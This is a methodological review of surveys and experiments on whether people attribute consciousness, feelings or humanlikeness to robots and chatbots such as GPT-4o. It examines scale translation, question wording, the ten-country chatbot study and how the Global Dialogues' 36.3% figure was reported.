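The English and Italian averages are very close. The largest difference, 0.15 points for the robot, is barely bigger than its margin of error of about 0.14. The English questionnaire asked about a "social robot" and the Italian one about a "humanoid robot", so this difference can't be attributed to language alone. The researchers don't report where the English-language participants lived, so it can't be treated as a difference between two countries either.

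Sarda Gou and colleagues conclude that the Italian results provide evidence of measurement invariance, meaning that the scale measures the same thing in the same way in both languages. They base this on the scale's reliability and on the order of the four entities, which was the same in both studies, but neither is enough to support that conclusion.

A simple model of one person's answer to one item is *answer* = *a* + *b* × *attributed awareness* + *noise*. Here *b* is how much the answer rises as the person attributes more awareness to the robot, and *a* is the item's starting level, which is lower for a statement that people are reluctant to accept. Comparing averages between two languages is fair only if each item has the same *a* and *b* in both.

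Suppose the Italian wording is slightly stronger and lowers every answer about the robot by 0.15. Translation would then account for the whole difference between the two robot scores, yet the Italian scale would look just as good as it does now. The researchers measured reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which depends on how answers to different items rise and fall together, so subtracting the same amount from every answer leaves it unchanged. The order of the robot, the dog and the rock would also stay the same, because the robot's score is more than a full point from each of the others.

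The translators rephrased the item "can understand why it has its own identity" because the Italian word *perché* means both "why" and "because". They could still have missed subtler shifts in meaning. If the wording led Italians to rate two of the 14 items one point lower, their average would fall by 0.14.

A proper test would fit the model to both sets of answers and check whether it still fits well when *a* and *b* must be equal across languages. It would also check whether the items form the same groups in both languages. Sarda Gou and colleagues found two groups in the English answers about the robot, one mostly about subjective experience and identity and the other about acting deliberately and locating oneself in time and space. The Italian study includes no such analysis. The English answers are public in Sarda Gou (2025), *The Development of the Awareness Attribution Scale ANONYMISED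 DATA*, so anyone who also had the Italian answers could run the test.

### What a robot "can" do

The robot's Italian score of 2.68 is 42% of the way from 1 to 5. That seems high next to Sophia's ratings, which were below 17 out of 100 for experience and below 40 for agency. One reason is that the Awareness Attribution Scale covers both feelings and practical abilities. Someone who denies that a robot has intense experiences may still agree that it "can know where it is", since some robot vacuum cleaners can map a room.

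Another reason may be the word "can", which appears in 11 of the 14 items. "A humanoid robot can think about an idea" might mean that robots on sale today do so, or that a humanoid robot is the kind of thing that could. The two readings differ little for dogs, because people know what existing dogs do. But robots are still changing, so someone could reasonably agree with the statement while believing that today's robots have no thoughts but future ones might. Ladak and colleagues also used "can", but they asked about a named product with a picture, which gave respondents less reason to imagine other machines.

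*Predicting the moral consideration of artificial intelligences* (Pauketat and Anthis, 2022) found that people attributed more emotional capacity to future AIs than to current ones. A later survey in five countries also distinguishes present from future AI. To learn what people think about existing machines, researchers would do better to ask "Does ChatGPT feel pain?" than "Can AI feel pain?"

Even a question about an existing product is somewhat ambiguous, because people may use mental terms without meaning them literally. Thellman and colleagues (2026) give the example of saying that the Roman Empire feared retaliation. Similarly, a chess player can say that a program "plans" an attack without having any view on what goes on inside it. It is harder to say that a program "feels pain" without meaning it literally, which may partly explain why AIs score higher for agency than for experience.

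### Rating a machine alone or beside a human

Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, describe findings that range from people rating a chatbot's capacity for emotion about as low as a rock's to a majority attributing consciousness to it. These findings are compatible, because the majorities include everyone who chose a number above the minimum, however low. In the 2024 survey by Colombatto and colleagues, ChatGPT's average of 12 out of 100 for states such as fear and pleasure was within the range of 5 to 17 that Ladak and colleagues found for AIs.

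The two studies also differed in what else people rated. A participant who has just rated a human near 100 and an ant well below that has reference points, and may feel that a chatbot should score lower still. Someone who rates only ChatGPT lacks these and might give it 30 without meaning that it feels more than an insect does.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best check on this. It used the same four questions on agency and experience as Ladak and colleagues but included no animals or humans for comparison. After acting as jurors in an experiment, 199 people in the US rated the generative AI systems they used in their own lives. Of these people, 66% rated both pain and pleasure at exactly 0. So people rate AI's experience very low even when they have no animals or humans to compare it with. The experiment might have lowered the ratings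 somewhat, because participants had read about accidents involving AI and learned that an AI system is not a legal person.

In the sample collected by Nguyen and colleagues, 34% of people chose a number above the minimum for pain, pleasure or both. In the survey by Colombatto and colleagues, 57% did so for ChatGPT's consciousness. Neither group rated animals or humans, so comparisons with them can't explain the 23-point gap. The surveys had different respondents and took place about two years apart, but the difference in questions probably explains much of the gap. Saying that a machine has a slight chance of being conscious is a weaker claim than saying that it can suffer or enjoy itself even a little.

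Comparison with other entities may have more influence on ratings of agency. In the survey by Colombatto and colleagues, people rated only ChatGPT and gave it an average of 59 out of 100 for intelligence. Participants in Banks and Li's study, who also rated no people or animals, gave AI in general 4.24 for agency on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly above the midpoint. When people rated AIs alongside animals, humans and objects, no AI scored above 39 out of 100. However, the two studies without comparisons asked about more abilities, including memory, at which computers excel, while Ladak and colleagues asked only about planning and self-control.

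In an earlier study using the English version of the Awareness Attribution Scale, Sarda Gou and colleagues asked 98 people to imagine a robot that behaved as if it were aware. Rated on its own, this robot averaged 3.20, well above the 2.83 that the social robot got when rated alongside a rock, a dog and a human. The instruction to imagine a robot that behaved this way could account for the whole difference.

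Experiments on related questions suggest that comparison can affect people's answers. In *Folk attribution of awareness to artificial systems*, 719 people in the UK took part in four experiments about humans and machines that varied in how sensitive they were to their surroundings. The more sensitive the human or machine, the more aware participants thought it was. When the researchers asked about consciousness as well as awareness, which added a comparison between the two concepts, participants rated highly sensitive machines as less aware than equally sensitive humans. In *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, Jacobs found something similar for art. People favoured human-made work over AI-made work more strongly when they had to choose between them than when they rated them on a numerical scale.

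Ladak and colleagues may already have the data to test directly whether the comparison entities lowered the AIs' ratings. Because they randomised the order of the entities, about 525 of their 975 participants should have rated an AI first, before seeing any animal or human. If those ratings are higher than the ones other participants gave the same AIs later, the comparison entities probably did lower the scores. The test would work best with all 14 AIs pooled, since only about 37 people would have started with ChatGPT.

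## Ten countries: rating a chatbot after talking to it

Most of the ratings above were based on a short description, a picture or people's memory of a machine. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had people in ten countries talk to a chatbot and then rate it. They found that 75% of participants rated the chatbot as conscious, counting only those who chose a number above the midpoint of the scale. The counting method behind the Waterloo survey's 67% therefore can't explain this figure.

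### Four minutes with GPT-4o

Between 12 August and 2 October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,100 people through an international panel company: 200 in the United States and 100 each in Germany, South Korea, Japan, India, Nigeria, Indonesia, Egypt, Mexico and Brazil. They had also planned a Chinese sample, but OpenAI's restrictions on access to its models prevented this. Participants answered in a language of their country, such as Hindi in India, Arabic in Egypt and English in Nigeria and the United States. The researchers excluded people who rushed, failed attention checks or wrote incoherent answers.

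Each participant chatted by text with OpenAI's GPT-4o in a window inside the survey. The conversation lasted at least four minutes, and participants could continue for up to one more minute. They had no task to complete. The researchers instructed the chatbot to stick to harmless everyday topics, such as favourite foods, and to use the participant's language.

Participants knew that they were talking to an AI. The researchers also told the chatbot not to say that it was human or claim human characteristics such as a body or emotions. Participants should therefore not have read anything like LaMDA's claim to Blake Lemoine that it was aware of its own existence, and their ratings should reflect how the chatbot conversed rather than what it claimed about itself. A chatbot that was free to describe its feelings might have scored higher. The instruction could even have lowered the ratings, since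 a chatbot that avoids a question about its favourite dish reminds the user that it doesn't eat. The researchers put the conversations online, so anyone can check how well GPT-4o followed the instruction.

Everyone in the study talked to the chatbot before rating it. No comparison group rated it without talking to it first, so the study cannot show whether the conversation itself raised the ratings.

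### What the 75% counts

Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 on ten items: how humanlike it was, and its competence, intelligence, warmth, consciousness, morality, soul, personality, feelings and empathy. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues counted a 4 or 5 as anthropomorphism, a 3 as neutral, and a 1 or 2 as no anthropomorphism. By this count, 68% of participants found the chatbot humanlike and 25% found it machinelike, while 90% found it intelligent, 78% empathetic and 75% conscious.

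These percentages are far from those for Americans surveyed at about the same time. In the 2024 survey by Colombatto and colleagues, at most 41% of respondents could have rated ChatGPT's consciousness in the upper half of the scale.

The results for the other items are a reason to be careful with the word "conscious". Schimmelpfennig and colleagues report that no more than 30% of participants chose 1 or 2 for any attribute, and that 4 or 5 was always more common than either 1 or 2 or the middle answer, 3. If this includes the items about feelings and a soul, as the wording implies, at least 70% chose 3 or higher for each. Since more people chose 4 or 5 than chose 3, at least 35% gave the chatbot a 4 or 5 on each of these two items.

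After four minutes of small talk, over a third of people attributed a soul to the chatbot. Many were probably describing how it came across, much as someone might say that a song has soul, though some may hold religious views on which a program could literally have one.

Participants may also have given high ratings as a way of praising the chatbot. When the researchers asked participants whether they would prefer an AI system that was more or less humanlike than the one they had just talked to, 80% chose more humanlike. Most participants therefore saw "humanlike" as a good quality, and presumably saw "competent", "warm" and "intelligent" the same way. Someone who had enjoyed the chat could have chosen high numbers throughout without considering each word separately.

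The 75% is a share of the participants, not of the ten countries' combined population. India and South Korea count equally, although India has more than 25 times as many people, and the United States counts twice as much as either. The article gives results by country for the humanlike item but not for "conscious" or "feelings".

If the 75% for "conscious" is a plain share of the whole sample, about 825 of the 1,100 participants chose 4 or 5. Even if all 600 participants in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil did so, the other 225 would have to come from the 500 participants in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea, so at least 45% of those 500 rated the chatbot as conscious. A more realistic 85% in the first six countries would imply 63% in the other four. There is no minimum for the United States alone, because the 900 participants elsewhere could account for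 all 825. Comparing this study with the American surveys therefore requires the American answers on their own.

### Conscious as opposed to unconscious

The meaning of a high rating depends partly on the words at the ends of the scale. For the humanlike item, these were "completely machine-like" and "completely humanlike". The article doesn't print the labels for "conscious", but Schimmelpfennig and colleagues cite the Godspeed questionnaire as one source of their items. The robotics researcher Christoph Bartneck and three colleagues published that questionnaire in 2009 to measure people's impressions of robots.

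In a Godspeed question, people choose a number from 1 to 5 between two opposite words. The HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024) lists five pairs under anthropomorphism: fake/natural, machinelike/humanlike, unconscious/conscious, artificial/lifelike, and moving rigidly/moving elegantly. The researchers most likely based their survey's consciousness item on the unconscious/conscious pair, though they may have reworded it.

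If those were the labels, a rating of 4 could mean two different things. In everyday English, an unconscious person is asleep, under anaesthetic or knocked out, which plainly doesn't describe a chatbot that answers within seconds and remembers what the user said a minute ago. One participant could therefore choose 4 because "conscious" seemed the better of the two words, meaning only that the chatbot was alert and responsive, while another could choose it because the chatbot seemed to have experiences of its own.

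People are less likely to think a question is about alertness when its labels mention "conscious experiences", as they did in the 2024 survey by Colombatto and colleagues. *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, which reported low ratings for imagined future systems, defined consciousness as the capacity for subjective experience. Part of the gap between these results and the 75% probably comes from what respondents took "conscious" to mean.

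The Godspeed pairs were also never meant as separate opinion questions. Bartneck explains that researchers normally give the items for a concept equal weight and combine them, so "conscious" would contribute one-fifth of a score for anthropomorphism. A vague word does little harm there because the other four pairs dilute it, but it matters much more when the answers to that one item are reported as a headline percentage.

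Translation is another complication. Bartneck has collected versions of the questionnaire in many languages, including seven of the nine that Schimmelpfennig and colleagues needed. The English translations below are close to literal.

| Language | Label at 1 | Label at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| English | unconscious | conscious |
| German | has no consciousness | has a consciousness |
| Japanese | does not possess consciousness | possesses consciousness |
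| Korean | without consciousness | with consciousness |
| Spanish and Portuguese | unconscious, unaware | conscious, aware |
| Arabic | not aware | aware |

The German and Japanese labels describe the machine as having consciousness. The Arabic labels describe it as aware, and the Spanish and Portuguese words can also mean this. It is easier to accept that a chatbot is aware of what someone has just typed than that it has consciousness. Three of the four samples that found the chatbot less humanlike spoke German, Japanese or Korean, and three of the six that found it more humanlike spoke Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. If the researchers used these translations, wording alone could produce a difference between the two groups of countries on the "conscious" item. Bartneck credits no Hindi or Indonesian translation, so the researchers would have needed other translations for those languages.

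### Two groups of countries

When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues compared the average ratings for humanlikeness, the ten countries fell into two groups. Participants in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil gave the chatbot an average of 3.98 out of 5. Those in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea gave it 3.29, still slightly above the neutral 3.

This published grouping uses only the humanlike item, so it does not show that Nigerians or Indonesians are more likely than Germans to think a chatbot is conscious or has feelings. The Ladak study of 26 entities found that a machine's position can change a great deal from one question to the next.

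The researchers grouped the countries after seeing their averages, which exaggerates the gap between the groups. Even if views did not differ between the ten countries, the averages would vary by chance with about 100 participants in each, and splitting them into the six highest and four lowest would produce a gap of about 0.18 points. The observed gap is 0.69, nearly four times as large, so chance and sorting can't account for most of it.

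Individuals differed more than countries did, and many Germans found the chatbot more humanlike than many Brazilians did. Within each group, the standard deviation (how widely answers spread around the average) was about 1.2 points, well over the gap between the groups.

Japan was in the lower group, alongside the United States and Germany. This result fits poorly with researchers' common suggestion that people in Japan attribute human qualities to machines more readily because Japanese traditions ascribe spirit to objects. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues raise this possibility in their introduction.

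The researchers also tested whether ratings were higher in countries whose cultures differ more from American culture, as measured by an index of cultural distance. The correlation was 0.52, but with only ten countries, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from slightly below zero to almost 0.9. The researchers describe the pattern as something to test with more countries.

The four countries in the lower group are also the four richest of the ten per person. National wealth is related to schooling, to how long people have used computers and to who joins online panels, and any of these could explain the difference. Response styles could also explain it, since people in some countries may choose high numbers more often on any scale. Ten countries are too few to separate these explanations.

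Age probably doesn't explain the gap. On the researchers' fitted curve, ratings of humanlikeness rise with age until about 48 and then fall, and a 20-year-old would rate the chatbot about half a point lower than a 48-year-old. The higher-scoring group includes Nigeria, Egypt and India, whose populations are much younger than those of Germany and Japan. If the samples reflected this, age should have lowered that group's averages.

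Neither previous AI use nor gender made a significant difference to how humanlike people found the chatbot. In the Waterloo survey, however, frequent users of ChatGPT rated it as more conscious. The two results are compatible because the questions differed, and because people who talk to a chatbot just before rating it have a recent conversation to judge by, even if they are novices.

### What people mentioned unprompted

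The researchers also asked participants to explain in their own words whether anything specific had made them feel that they were or were not talking to a human. Fewer than 0.5% of the 1,100 participants (at most five people) mentioned consciousness, although about 825 had rated the chatbot as conscious.

To count the mentions, three of the researchers read the answers of 80 participants and drew up a list of themes. They added themes from earlier research, such as consciousness and morality, for a total of 38. Google's AI model Gemini then labelled everyone's answers in the original languages. A mention counted whether it was positive or negative, so "it replied quickly" and "it was too slow" both went under response speed.

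The most common themes were the flow of the conversation (32.1% of participants), how well the chatbot understood the user's perspective (24.4%), response speed (22.5%) and authenticity (18.4%). Qualities that participants had rated highly came up much less often.

| Quality | Rated 4 or 5 | Mentioned in open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 90% | 8.8% |
| Empathetic | 78% | 5.5% |
| Conscious | 75% | under 0.5% |

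The labelling was rough. Two researchers independently labelled the answers of 100 participants, and their average agreement was 0.28 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They then combined their labels into an answer key. Gemini scored 0.53 out of 1 against it, on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly assigned themes. We can learn almost nothing from this check about the consciousness label in particular, because a theme this rare would turn up about once in 100 people, if at all. Still, the main result would hold even if Gemini had missed nine out of every ten mentions of consciousness, because the true figure would be below 5%.

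Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that people judge how humanlike a chatbot is by how it converses, not by whether it seems sentient or conscious. They suggest that the high ratings may arise because the survey presented these words and required an answer. If so, most participants had not been thinking about consciousness until they reached the item.

But people may believe something and have no reason to mention it. The open questions were about which clues had made the chatbot seem human. Someone explaining how they knew that a stranger on the telephone was a person and not a recording would mention the hesitations or the jokes. Hardly anyone would say that the stranger was conscious, although everyone would believe it. Similarly, a participant who decided that the chatbot was conscious because it seemed to understand them would probably write "it understood me", which Gemini would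 classify under the user's perspective.

The figures for intelligence support this objection. Only 8.8% of participants mentioned intelligence, but that is poor evidence that the other 91% thought the chatbot was stupid. Negative mentions counted too, so almost nobody wrote that the chatbot had seemed like a machine because it lacked consciousness. Participants seem to have had a good opportunity to say so, since Gemini's labels also covered a third open question, apparently about the biggest differences between humans and AI systems.

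But this objection doesn't explain why people mentioned consciousness so much less often, relative to its high ratings, than intelligence or empathy. There were about 10 high ratings for every mention of intelligence, about 14 for empathy, and more than 150 for consciousness. If people tended to name clues instead of conclusions, that should have affected all three qualities. The difference may be partly because "intelligent" and "empathetic" are everyday ways to describe how someone talks, while "conscious" is not.

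The open answers are therefore good evidence for the researchers' claim about which features people notice, but weak evidence about whether people believe the chatbot is conscious. Most likely, very few people were thinking about consciousness during the chat, and most were willing to apply the word once they saw it in the survey. In Peters's terms, many may have had something short of a full belief. The article lists the ratings first in one place and the open questions first in another, so the order is unclear. If participants rated the chatbot on "conscious" before writing their answers, they left out a word they had just seen, which would strengthen the researchers' reading.

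A follow-up could settle much of this by asking people who chose 4 or 5 what they meant. If most said they meant that the chatbot had paid attention, the 75% would mainly reflect perceived attentiveness.

### Four versions of the same chatbot

In a second study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested whether making a chatbot more humanlike changes how people see it. They recruited 2,400 people, 400 each in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil, and assigned each person to one of four versions of GPT-4o. They wrote down their sample size and analysis in advance, but an upload problem kept them from formally registering the plan.

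The versions differed in presentation (humanlike or machinelike) and manner (sociable or factual). The humanlike chatbot had a human emoji and a first name (Alex in English), wrote informally with emojis, and varied the speed and length of its replies. The machinelike one had a robot emoji and replied quickly in a steady, neutral style. The sociable chatbot was warm and empathetic, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's personality, while the factual one kept to the topic.

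| Version | Rise in humanlike rating (1–5 scale) |
|---|---|
| Machinelike presentation, factual manner | (baseline) |
| Humanlike presentation, factual manner | 0.20 |
| Machinelike presentation, sociable manner | 0.18 |
| Humanlike presentation, sociable manner | 0.39 |

Presentation and manner had effects of similar size, and their combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the two. The total increase of 0.39 is modest, about a third of a standard deviation, and smaller than the 0.69 difference between the two groups of countries in the first study. All four versions ran on the same fluent model, so even the least humanlike one conversed well.

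The researchers write in their abstract that the changes raised anthropomorphism in all the countries they sampled. In the results for individual countries, however, the full combination of changes produced a statistically significant rise in humanlikeness only in Brazil, Germany and the United States. This is only limited evidence of a cultural difference, because each version had only about 100 users per country, and a true rise of 0.39 would then reach significance only about 60% of the time. Even if the effect had been identical in all six countries, two or three of them would probably have fallen short of significance. Participants as a whole did not entrust more money to the humanlike versions in a game played for real payments, although some measures of reported trust rose in Brazil and fell in Japan.

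The most humanlike version got significantly higher ratings than the baseline on seven of the ten items, but not on intelligence, competence or consciousness. It may still have raised consciousness ratings, but the study was large enough that a true rise of more than about 0.27 points is unlikely, assuming those ratings varied about as much as the ratings of humanlikeness.

By elimination, the seven items that rose include feelings and having a soul, but not consciousness. This is strange if "conscious" means having subjective experience, because a chatbot that seems to feel more should then also seem more conscious. It makes more sense if participants took "conscious" to mean alert or mentally capable, which would group it with intelligence and competence, the two items whose ratings followed the same pattern.

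Other research suggests that people treat a chatbot's feeling and thinking as separate. Smit (2026), in *The Right Kind of Human-Like*, analysed 373 people's perceptions of text-based chatbots and distinguished humanlike appearance, capacities and personality. Within capacities, the ability to feel and desire formed a different group from the abilities to think, choose and communicate. A warmer chatbot could therefore seem more humanlike in personality without seeming better at thinking. In *Folk attribution of awareness to artificial systems*, people rated machines as more aware the more sensitive the machines were to their surroundings. If participants in the ten-country study took "conscious" to mean "aware", emojis and a friendly tone should hardly have mattered, because the same model was following the conversation in every version.

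Two other explanations are possible. The ratings for consciousness may already have been too high to rise much. This is plausible for intelligence, which 90% of participants in the first study had rated 4 or 5, but less so for consciousness, which at 75% was not far above humanlikeness at 68%. Or people may hold fairly settled views about whether a computer program can be conscious, and a name and a warmer tone may be too superficial to change them. The ratings alone don't show whether people held settled views or used the word loosely. Testing a version that openly claimed to be conscious, as LaMDA did with Lemoine, might show which, because the claim would give people a reason to think the chatbot had experiences without making it any more alert.

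## Surveys of 70 and of five countries: whether AI is, or has seemed, conscious

Participants in the ten-country study rated a chatbot they had used for a few minutes. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit research group, asked people in dozens of countries about their own past experiences with AI. In one round of its Global Dialogues surveys, 36.3% of participants said they had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. The project has since told readers that one in three people believe their AI might be conscious, but that does not follow from those answers.

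### How the Global Dialogues work

Each round has about 1,000 participants, and in 2025 the project planned to run a round every two months. It recruits participants through Prolific, the paid research platform that several of the American teams also used. Simon Banks (2025), in *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development*, a case study for Prolific's website, explains that the recruiters group countries into regions and give each region a target based on its share of the world's population. If 8.5% of the world's people live in Southeast Asia, for example, 8.5% of the sample should come from there. In regions where Prolific has many members, the recruiters also set targets by sex and country. Where it has few, anyone in the region can take part, first come, first served, so one country could fill most of the region's places. If a group fills too slowly, the recruiters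 advertise to it again and redistribute the remaining places.

Everyone in the sample has signed up to do online studies for money, so regional targets can't make it genuinely representative of the world, although Banks says it is. In *The Global Representativeness Index*, an audit from within the project, Hadfield (2026) describes the sampling as purposive rather than random and finds that rural people are severely underrepresented. The "70 countries" in the project's publicity is a rough figure for the whole series. Hadfield counts 57 in the fourth round and about 60 in the sixth.

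Participants in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* join a session of about 30 minutes on Remesh, a platform for live group discussion. The project translates its questions into seven languages by machine, and people then adapt the translations. Participants answer in their own words and vote on one another's answers, while the software translates everyone's contributions. An algorithm uses the votes to rank the answers by how widely people agree with them. *Global Dialogues* describes this as deliberation. Its advantage over a plain questionnaire is that the project can see people's reasons. However, participants may read other people's views before they answer a later question. Someone who has just read about a stranger confiding in a chatbot may more easily remember doing something similar.

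The consciousness result is part of the Collective Intelligence Project's work on relationships between people and AI. *People are relying on AI for emotional support* draws on survey rounds from March, May and August 2025 for this work. The consciousness question had 1,023 answers, but only 986 people took part in March, so the project must have asked it in May or August.

### Two questions in one

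The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 36.3% "have felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious". On the project's blog, its research director, Zarinah Agnew, paraphrases the main question but quotes a follow-up. The follow-up also mentioned both emotions and consciousness, asking what had given people the impression that the AI "understood your emotions or seemed conscious". Shevlin describes the survey as being about people who had believed their chatbot to be sentient or conscious, leaving out the part about emotions.

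Combining the two halves makes the question double-barrelled. The invented figures below show how much that matters. In each case, 363 of 1,000 people truthfully answer yes.

| Invented experiences of 1,000 people | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Felt only that an AI understood their emotions | 280 | 40 |
| Felt both | 60 | 200 |
| Felt only that an AI seemed conscious | 23 | 123 |
| **Total answering yes** | **363** | **363** |
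| **Total who felt that an AI seemed conscious** | **83** | **323** |

In case A, AI has seemed conscious to 8% of people, and in case B, to 32%. The published percentage is equally consistent with both cases. The project could have distinguished them by asking about emotions and consciousness separately.

The word "understood" is also ambiguous. A chatbot that replies appropriately to a message about a bereavement has understood the writer's emotions in the sense of identifying them correctly. "Truly" suggests something deeper, but a participant could easily take it to mean "accurately". Many had opportunities to feel understood in this sense, since 42.8% of people in the project's surveys used AI for emotional support or personal issues at least once a week. That is more than the 36.3% who said yes, so in principle every yes could have come from a regular user who felt understood and never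 wondered about consciousness.

Agnew quotes five answers to the follow-up question and reports how many participants agreed with each. Forty-nine agreed that the AI had slowly started to change its tone, 45 that it gave the feedback they expected, 39 that it claimed to understand human feelings, 38 that it selected the tasks they needed, and 34 that it understood exactly what they meant and made great suggestions. None of these answers mentions consciousness, and at least two read like praise for a useful product. This is weak evidence for case A over case B, because Agnew chose the answers from what may have been hundreds and doesn't report how many people voted on each.

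Two of the quoted answers call the AI "she" or "he", but these pronouns aren't clear evidence of anthropomorphism. The software translates answers automatically, and the term for artificial intelligence is grammatically feminine in Spanish, for instance, so a literal translation could have produced the "she".

A no is much easier to interpret than a yes. Someone who says no to "A or B" has denied both, so the 63.7% who said no had never felt that an AI seemed conscious, and at most 36.3% of participants ever had. Careless answers would not change this limit much. In the ten-country study, 342 people failed an attention check, and the researchers kept 1,100 others. If a fifth of the Global Dialogues participants had answered yes or no at random, 33% of the others would have said yes.

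This limit is hard to reconcile with the ten-country study, in which 75% of participants rated a chatbot 4 or 5 out of 5 for "conscious". The Global Dialogues took place later, when people had had more time to meet an AI that seemed conscious, and the question covered every AI they had ever used. Both differences should have raised the figure. The samples also differed, but the wording probably explains more of the gap of nearly 40 points. Being truly understood, or meeting something that seemed conscious, sounds like an unusual event, while a high rating for "conscious" can just mean that a chatbot was alert. The low Global Dialogues figure is another reason to think that many people in the ten-country study used the word loosely.

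### From "seemed" to "believe"

The project's own writers, including Agnew, have described the 36.3% in several ways. One description appears in *How the World Lives with AI*, a Collective Intelligence Project blog post that summarises the year's findings. ScienceAlert's *Is AI Conscious?* (2026) brought the figure to a wider audience. Julian Koplin and Megan Frances Moss wrote the article for The Conversation after the biologist Richard Dawkins suggested that the chatbot Claude might be conscious.

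| Where the description appears | What roughly one in three people have done |
|---|---|
| Collective Intelligence Project, index | felt that an AI understood their emotions or seemed conscious |
| Agnew, main text | had moments when AI seemed conscious or understanding |
| Agnew, opening summary | considered that AI might be conscious |
| Collective Intelligence Project, post on emotional support | believe their AI showed consciousness at some point |
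| Collective Intelligence Project, year's findings | believe that their AI might be conscious |
| ScienceAlert | thought their chatbot might be conscious |

From the third row on, the part about emotions is missing. The verb also changes, from one expressing an impression to one expressing a thought or belief, and in the fifth row the tense changes from past to present. The fifth row's sentence appears a few paragraphs above the original 36.3% result in the same post. The version of the index on the project's main website has nearly the same text but lacks that sentence.

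Someone who doesn't believe AI is conscious might still be startled by a chatbot's reply and feel for a second that somebody is there. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), participants rated on a scale from 0 to 100 how conscious or sentient AI assistants seem during an interaction. They used the same scale to rate whether AI assistants actually are conscious or sentient "in a fundamental sense". The first rating correlated only weakly, at 0.28 to 0.30, with other items, presumably including the second. If so, how conscious AI seems to people accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in whether they think it is conscious. The researchers analysed the ratings of how conscious AI seems separately from the other items.

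The 36.3% figure from the Global Dialogues question does not measure how many people believe that their AI might be conscious, and the share who believe this could be higher or lower. Someone who has never had the impression of a mind in a chatbot can still think, on general grounds, that nobody can rule one out. At least half of the Americans whom Dreksler and colleagues surveyed saw some chance that a conscious AI already existed, and many of them would presumably agree that their chatbot might be conscious.

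ScienceAlert's version also refers to chatbot users instead of survey participants. If a tenth of the participants had never used a chatbot, 36.3% of all participants would be about 40% of users. Koplin and Moss then ask how anyone knows that these people are wrong. That question makes sense for people who hold a view about chatbots, but many who said yes may only have been reporting that a chatbot once understood how they felt.

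The Collective Intelligence Project intended to repeat a core set of questions in every round to track changes over time. Its index covers seven rounds but gives only one result for consciousness, which can't show whether the impression is becoming more common. Koplin and Moss were still using the "one in three" figure in May 2026. If the project asks again, the total could rise merely because more people have turned to chatbots for comfort and felt understood, so it would learn more by asking separately about feeling understood and about AI seeming conscious.

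### Arabic speakers and Southern Europeans

Agnew describes the consciousness question as one of the sharpest cultural divides in the project's data, writing that people in Arabic-speaking regions rejected AI consciousness "categorically" while those in Southern Europe were open to it. The article gives no percentage or number of people for either group. "Categorically" may describe how people explained their answers rather than how many said no. Agnew also uses the word for the explanations of those who answered no, which tended to be flat denials, while those who answered yes tended to describe personal experiences. A region could produce many flat denials and still have a sizeable minority who said yes.

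The recruitment targets give a rough idea of how many people were involved. Southern Europe has a little under 2% of the world's population and the Arab countries about 6%, so a proportional sample of 1,023 would include about 20 Southern Europeans and 60 people from Arab countries. The real numbers could be quite different, because by Hadfield's measure 20% of the May sample and 27% of the August sample would have had to come from other regions to match the world's population. In a group of 20, one changed answer moves the result by five percentage points.

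The two groups may also differ in other ways. One is defined by language and the other by geography, and "Arabic-speaking regions" could mean either Arab countries or the people who chose to answer in Arabic. Agnew suggests that religious or cultural worldviews may explain the scepticism. This is plausible, but checking it would require figures showing, for example, whether religious Southern Europeans answered like religious Arabic speakers. The result also does not simply match the ten-country study, in which participants in Egypt, who answered in Arabic, belonged to the group of countries that found the chatbot more humanlike. However, that rating did not measure belief in the chatbot's consciousness.

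Even very large regional gaps in this series can depend on very few people's answers. The Collective Intelligence Project reports the widest disagreement on a question about AI's effect on personal relationships, with 13% agreement in Central Asia and 88% in Central America. Central Asia has about 1% of the world's population, so a sample proportional to population would include about ten people from there per round.

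Agnew also gives a "cultural divergence" score of 0.327 for the sceptics and 0.239 for the believers, and infers that scepticism may depend on worldview, while the experience of AI consciousness may be more universal "once people are open to it". The article doesn't define the score. It can't be the most natural measure, which is how much the share of people giving each answer varies between regions, because with only two possible answers that variation would be the same for sceptics and believers. If 30% of people in one region say yes and 60% in another, then 70% and 40% say no, and the gap is 30 points for both answers.

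Dividing the variation by the average share would give the rarer answer the higher score. Only 36.3% said yes, so believers should have scored higher than sceptics, but Agnew reports the reverse. The scores may instead describe the written explanations, for instance how far voters from different regions disagreed about each side's reasons. If so, they would show that people in different cultures reject AI consciousness for different reasons, not that cultures differ more in their share of sceptics than in their share of believers, which is impossible.

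### What people say would convince them

In the same work, 1,024 people judged how convincing various behaviours would be as signs that an AI was conscious. Agnew gives figures for four of the behaviours.

| Behaviour of the AI | Somewhat or very convincing |
|---|---|
| Asks spontaneous questions that suggest real curiosity | 58.3% |
| Learns and adapts significantly over time | 54.3% |
| Discusses its own goals, motivations or intentions | 49.5% |
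| Makes statements of empathy | 36.5% |

Agnew ranks learning and adaptation first, at 54.3%, "followed by" spontaneous questions, even though the figure given for those is higher, at 58.3%. Agnew may have made a mistake in the ranking or in one of the numbers, or may have ranked the behaviours by "very convincing" answers alone. It is worth checking the data before citing learning as the public's top criterion for consciousness.

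The gap between empathy and the rest is more reliable, because empathy trails by at least 13 points. Agnew concludes that people judge AI consciousness by sophisticated behaviour and not by what a system says about emotions. The figures support the first part, but nearly half of the participants would be at least somewhat convinced by an AI that talked about its own goals, which is also a matter of what the system says. When participants explained what had actually impressed them, one of the most common answers was that the AI claimed to understand human feelings. People may underestimate how much such statements affect them.

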